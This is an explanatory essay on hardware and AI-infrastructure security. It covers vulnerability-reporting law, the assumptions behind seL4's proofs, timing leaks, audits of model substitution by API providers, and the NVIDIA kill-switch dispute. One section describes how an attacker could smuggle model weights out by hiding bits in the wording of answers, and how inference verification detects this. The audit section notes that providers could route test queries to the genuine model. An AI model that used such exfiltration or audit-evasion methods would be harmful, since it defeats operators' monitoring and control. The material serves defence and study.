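Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty covers hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go through a common platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares them with its counterparts in other EU countries, but can delay this for security reasons. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

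The Act does not require a report on a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, so NVIDIA would have had no duty to report GPUThor even if the deadlines had already applied in April. While the law was in draft, dozens of security specialists objected that a store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals, and that governments might use the reports for their own surveillance. The final text addresses these concerns only in part, by allowing national teams to hold back sensitive details.

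China's rules, in force since 1 September 2021, require companies that provide network products (both hardware and software) to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Researchers generally may not publish a vulnerability before the provider has a fix, and may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the provider.

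| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Known exploitation | Knowledge of the flaw |
| First deadline | 24 hours | Two days |
| Who usually knows first | An attacker, then the manufacturer | The finder, then the manufacturer |
| Who learns next | A national response team and ENISA | The ministry, usually before a fix exists |

Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the Chinese ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one that belongs to the country's main intelligence service. The ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library. An engineer at the division had reported the flaw in November 2021 to the American foundation that maintains the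 library.

The Chinese rule affects embargoes that begin outside China. T-Head, whose processor had the GhostWrite flaw, is Chinese. If it followed the rule after CISPA's report, the ministry knew about the flaw about two months before Scaleway did. If Intel briefed Lenovo and Alibaba today about a flaw like Spectre that affected their products, both companies would apparently have to tell the Chinese government within two days. A chip maker can avoid this by not briefing such companies, but their customers then have to wait longer for patches.

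## What can be assured about a system from its documentation

An engineer who argues from a manual that a system is safe gets a conditional guarantee. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the statements that each layer below behaves as its documentation describes, and let G be the guarantee. The argument then establishes

(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ⟹ G.

On a machine where one of these statements is false, it establishes nothing about G. Even a bug-free program can lose its data on a chip with the GhostWrite flaw, because that chip lets other programs bypass the page table.

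A layer can also do everything in its description and still defeat the guarantee. Suppose a manual describes an instruction that adds two numbers and stores the sum in a register. A chip that does this correctly, but also leaves a copy of the sum where another program can find it, matches the manual. An engineer can conclude from the manual that the sum will be right, but not that it will stay private. To conclude that, the engineer must also know that the instruction has no other effects, which manuals seldom specify.

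### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that it works as specified. In 2009 the seL4 project had proved only that the kernel's C code matches its specification. It has since shown that the specification implies security properties, such as keeping programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission. On some types of processor the proof also covers the compiled machine code, so nobody there has to trust the compiler. The proofs rule out whole classes of common mistakes, including buffer overflows, although seL4's developers note that not every property holds on every platform.

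The developers also publish a list of what the proofs take for granted, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The kernel's assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | A mistake in the code that enters or leaves the kernel |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A Rowhammer bit flip, or a core that miscalculates |
| The kernel manages caches and stored address translations correctly | The processor uses an outdated translation |
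| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | The kernel starts in a state that the proofs do not cover |
| The developers found every condition for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally | They overlooked one |
| Other devices do not misuse their direct access to main memory | A GPU overwrites the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every way for information to leak | Timing leaks, which the developers know the model omits |

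The assumption about devices is a serious obstacle for an AI server, because a GPU reads and writes main memory directly. For the proofs to apply, someone would also have to verify the GPU's driver. Outsiders can't do that for an NVIDIA GPU, since its firmware and part of its driver are closed. An IOMMU could confine the GPU, but the guarantee would then depend on the IOMMU and the software that configures it.

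seL4's developers say that these assumptions are not limitations, because a user has a few specific statements to check instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is a fair defence. Most systems rest on at least as many assumptions, and nobody has written them down.

### Why the kernel's developers want a contract about time

The kernel's developers cannot close the timing gap alone. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, tested whether an operating system could stop two programs from communicating through a shared processor core. One program used the core's caches or predictors in a pattern, and the other timed its own work to read the pattern. Whenever the core switched between the two programs, the researchers applied every reset operation that the processor's manufacturers had documented.

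At least one such channel stayed open on each of the four chips, three from Intel and one using an Arm design. The record of recent branches leaked on every chip. Intel's manual offered no way to reset only the parts inside a core, so the researchers had to empty the whole cache system, which took up to 12 milliseconds on the oldest chip. A command that Intel added after Spectre worked better. Its first version left two channels open, but a later version closed the rest on the chips that supported it, which suggests that makers can fix the problem when they try.

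Ge and colleagues pointed out that a maker can truthfully say its chip operates as specified even though no operating system relying on that specification can prevent the leak. They proposed an addition to the instruction manual, which would guarantee that:

- the operating system can either divide or reset every component that programs share
- it can divide any component that programs use at the same moment
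- the manual describes how to do this and gives the longest time a reset can take.

The duration of a reset may depend on what the previous program did, which would be another leak. If the operating system knows the time limit, it can always wait that long. This contract would let software stop leaks, while leakage contracts only describe what a chip may reveal.

The slowdown from resetting and dividing caches looks tolerable. Ge and colleagues measured that resetting the data cache closest to the core takes about a microsecond, and they cite earlier work in which dividing the large shared cache caused an average slowdown of 7%. They had no good solution for the connections between cores and memory, which existing hardware cannot divide.

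*Time Protection* (2018) argues that operating systems should treat isolation in time as a primary duty, like memory protection. Heiser adds in *For Safety's Sake* that safety also requires it, since an unrelated task must not delay a critical one. Intel's Hyper-Threading erratum describes such a delay.

### Eight assumptions at two per cent each

Suppose a claim about a system needs eight assumptions, and each has a 2% chance of being false. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

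1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 14.9%.

If each of the eight assumptions has a 2% chance of failing, and their failures may not be independent, the chance that at least one fails is between 2%, if they always fail together, and 16% (8 × 2%), if no two ever fail together. A list of assumptions that each look safe can therefore leave about one chance in seven that the claim is unsupported.

One objection is that nobody can measure these probabilities. Before GPUThor, for example, an owner would probably have greatly underestimated the chance that ECC fails against Rowhammer. The probabilities also change over time. An assumption that looked safe when ten people were searching for flaws may look much worse when thousands of AI agents are.

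Another objection is that a single flaw can break several assumptions. If a chip ignores the page table, the kernel, the sandbox and the storage of encryption keys all fail at once. For given individual failure rates, this overlap lowers the chance that at least one protection fails, but it makes a backup more likely to fail along with the protection it supports. If a claim fails only when two protections both fail, and each has a 2% chance of failing, the risk is 0.04% if the failures are independent. If the same flaw always defeats both, the risk is 2%, or fifty times as high.

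These objections rule out quoting 14.9% as the risk of a real system. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing designs, because it shows what an engineer gains by removing an assumption. With four assumptions instead of eight, the 14.9% falls to about 7.8%, and a smaller system would show a similar improvement at other values.

### Copied weights and escaping programs

Suppose a company says that nobody can copy its model's weights from its servers. This is true only if the GPU keeps programs apart, the inference server sends out only answers, and there is no other way out. GPUBreach broke the first condition, and a flaw in SGLang broke the second. A manual can't establish the third, because it can't list routes that nobody intended. The company can support a narrower claim much better, such as how long it would take to copy the weights by a particular route.

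An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the model's weights in the wording of its answers and collect them as an ordinary customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a check in which a verifier repeats the computation with the same random seed and compares the tokens. A token that fails the check could carry up to log₂ V bits of hidden data, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

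Each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry up to 17 bits. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.12 trillion bits, so an attacker whose output isn't checked would need about 66 billion tokens to send them all. If the verifier allows at most two mismatches per hundred tokens, the attacker needs more than two trillion tokens, even when the positions of the mismatches also carry information. However, this check can't detect weights that leave through another network port.

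Saying that a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted software, "contains" a program may mean that the program cannot alter anything outside it. seL4's integrity proof supports this kind of claim without relying on seL4's assumption about leaks. "Contains" may also mean that the program cannot learn secrets or send them out. For that claim, the proof covers only channels through the kernel's stored data. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, the sending program sent data without breaking any memory protection rule.

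The sandbox claim is also weaker when the program needs a GPU. The flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit let an attacker escape the container through the software that attached the GPU, even if the container's own restrictions were correct. An operator running an untrusted AI agent would do better to give it no direct GPU access and let it send requests to a model on another machine.

### Checking which model a provider runs

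A provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model, or with a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that customers have trouble detecting this from the text of the answers. Classifiers trained to tell 8-bit copies from the original models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers also tried model equality testing (MET), which compares a sample of the provider's answers with a sample from the genuine model. When one answer in five came from an 8-bit copy, MET flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one.

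Complete substitution is easier to detect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each a particular model at one of three services, with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model by its answers to chosen questions. Eleven endpoints failed the test. LLMmap wrongly fails about 3% of endpoints that serve the advertised model, so it would have failed fewer than one of the 24 on average if all had served the model they advertised. A failure does not prove which model was running, or that the seller knew of any substitution.

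A customer who checks only the quality of the answers could miss that one model has been substituted for another. When tested with LLMmap, one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a test of hard science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini 44.6%. The difference is clear only on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%.

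*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles providers that substitute only some answers. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to score each answer the provider returns:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ measures how unlikely token t of the answer is under the advertised model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ under that model, and σₜ² is its variance. If the sₜ values for an answer should add up to about 120, with a standard deviation of 10, but add up to 155, then z is (155 − 120)/10 = 3.5. An honest provider's settings, such as a higher temperature, shift all the z scores together, so the auditor first picks the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

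With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the method wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. But in one test it never detected the previous version of the same model, even with 400 requests, presumably because that version's answers were also typical of the advertised model.

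*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gets much stronger results with a method that requires more from the provider. A server picks each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total. If the provider shares the random seed, a verifier with a trusted copy of the model can reproduce the noise and measure how far the provider's token falls below the verifier's own choice. If the verifier's best token has a total of 12.4 and the provider sent one with 12.1, the gap of 0.3 may be due to rounding, but a gap of 7 would be hard to explain that way.

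Over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. Comparing tokens this way separated 4-bit copies of a model from honest servers almost perfectly within 300 tokens, although small temperature changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. Customers can already use the method on open models without the provider's help at temperature zero, because there is no sampling noise.

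| Method | What the auditor needs | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Reference answers from known models | 3% | Missed 5% of complete substitutions |
| MET, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Answers from the genuine model | 4.7% | Missed 18.7% of complete substitutions |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | At most 6.9% | Caught 0 to 100% of cases with 10% substitution; median 99% |
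| *DiFR* | The weights and usually the random seed | Depends on the threshold | Near-perfect for 4-bit copies after 300 tokens |

The error rates are not directly comparable because the tests involved different kinds of cheating. Zhang and colleagues measured theirs on only six endpoints, which they had set up themselves. Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they cannot use the two methods that work best on subtle changes. The model's owner can run those methods on its own servers, however, and might catch faults like the ones that degraded Claude.

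All these checks cover past answers to the auditor's own requests. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Attestation avoids this problem, but the customer must trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and TEE.fail showed how an operator can forge an attestation report. A correct answer also doesn't show what else the provider did with the request, such as keeping a copy.

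### The dispute over hidden functions in NVIDIA's chips

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. They also raised the possibility that the chips could be switched off remotely. In August, NVIDIA denied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs contain any of these and argued that they never should.

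NVIDIA mainly argues that a built-in control would give attackers a single point to attack. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but included a backdoor for the authorities. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with it. NVIDIA distinguishes such hardware from optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

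The Chip Security Act, which American lawmakers introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to countries such as China by making chips easier to locate. An amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would require exported chips to have a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them illegally. An earlier committee draft lists location checks by signal, on-site audits and certificates as acceptable mechanisms.

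Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how timing a signal can limit how far away a chip could be. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with signed proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip at most 100t km away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, which places it within 500 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

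A slow network can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but a chip can't reply faster than the signal travels. Checking a chip's location by its reply time can still fail if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from a computer near the server.

NVIDIA has since built something similar and disclosed it publicly. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that estimates a chip's position from communication delays and uses the chip's confidential-computing functions. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to run this kind of tool, called Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

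In March 2026 a trade association to which NVIDIA belongs publicly called the Act's requirements for such checks untested and possibly unfeasible. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA's staff privately told him that the company could comply. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Its chief executive told the Senate on 3 December that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

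Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had by then agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises an objection to relying on audits instead of signals. Rehman, who has no legal training but read the committee's March text, notes that it allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so an owner who knows the date could move chips back beforehand.

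The Act provides for locating chips but not for disabling them. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter proposal that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. This would be much closer to the kill switch that NVIDIA rejects, even if the law made the mechanism public.

### What evidence could settle it

A researcher could prove the accusation, which NVIDIA denies, by demonstrating a command that disables an H20 without its owner's consent, provided others could repeat the result. Internal design documents could also show that NVIDIA built the function on purpose. Fleet Intelligence shows only that NVIDIA's chips can help establish their location when suitable software is running, which their attestation functions already implied.

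Proving that a chip has no hidden functions is much harder. A hidden function might respond only to a secret 128-bit number, and trying every possibility at a billion attempts per second would take about 10²² years. Outsiders also lack a full list of what the chip contains. The H100 registers that Gu and colleagues could not identify are probably ordinary controls, but the registers used in the iPhone attack would have looked equally ordinary.

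The owner can test some parts of the accusation. A chip cannot report its position without sending data, so an owner who records all traffic leaving an isolated network can rule out reports sent over that network. A remote shutdown requires an incoming message, unless the chip has a timer or needs regular authorization to keep running. Blocking unknown traffic therefore protects the owner against many hidden functions, but it doesn't show whether they exist.

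To go further, inspectors would need the circuit design, the firmware's source code and a way to confirm that the chips on sale match both. They could rebuild the firmware and compare it with the version on the chip, and examine sample chips under a microscope. NVIDIA names independent validation as part of good security, but its statement cites no outside inspection of the H20. A complete inspection seems unlikely, because it would have to satisfy Chinese officials without giving them NVIDIA's trade secrets. NVIDIA's denial may well be true, since discovery of a hidden switch would ruin its business, but that motive doesn't establish what the chip contains.

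### Which assumptions each remedy removes

Fuller specifications help most with the assumption that a component does nothing beyond what its documentation describes. A specification that covered timing would let an operating system close leaks that its developers cannot even describe today. But a specification is only the maker's claim until someone tests it, and the maker can also change it to fit the product, as NVIDIA did for Hopper's FP8 sums.

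If a system's design is open, outsiders can check or prove claims about it. They still have to trust that the factory built that design, and openness helps only if someone does the checking. The flaw in EDK II, for example, was in public code for at least 16 years.

A second layer of protection reduces risk only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. An H100's confidential mode relies on Intel's TDX to secure the rest of the system, so the two are not independent. A verifier that recomputes a model's answers on another maker's chips, with separately written software, is closer to independent, but it requires extra computing, and rounding differences cause some harmless mismatches.

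With unshared machines, a customer no longer has to make assumptions about other customers' programs, but it still has to make the same assumptions about the provider, the firmware and malicious requests. Even so, unshared machines are probably the best first step for a company with valuable weights.

Operators who monitor a system expect some assumption about it to fail and look for the consequences. Suppose a separate network device limits a server's outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, which is ample for text. Copying the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would take 13 days, compared with 19 minutes on an unrestricted gigabit connection. The limit works whether the attacker came in through the driver, the inference server or an unknown flaw, but only if the device itself is sound and the server has no other connection. The management controller's port may provide one.

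### Whether makers should publish more

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep designs private. Competitors could copy them, and software would depend on details that manufacturers want to change in the next generation. Publication also helps attackers, since AI models find more bugs when given a description of what the code is supposed to do. If a flaw is in a circuit that nobody can patch, attackers may benefit for years.

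Secrecy has already failed to keep hardware details from the most patient people. Attackers learned of Apple's hidden registers, and researchers worked out NVIDIA's memory layout, without any published description. Owners, who have less time and skill, did not discover these details. AI tools will probably make such details easier to reconstruct, which would make secrecy less protective without reducing its harm to owners.

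A manufacturer can publish part of a design without publishing all of it. Ge and colleagues wanted their contract to reveal no more of the design than security requires, and they accepted that it might change from one processor version to the next. On the same principle, a GPU maker could publish which components customers share, how to clear them, how precisely each instruction adds, what error correction the memory uses and what every register reachable from the host is for. An owner could use all of this to check a claim, but it would not be enough for a competitor to build a chip. The maker could give the full circuit design to independent laboratories under confidentiality agreements, although only people who trust a laboratory would be convinced by its findings.
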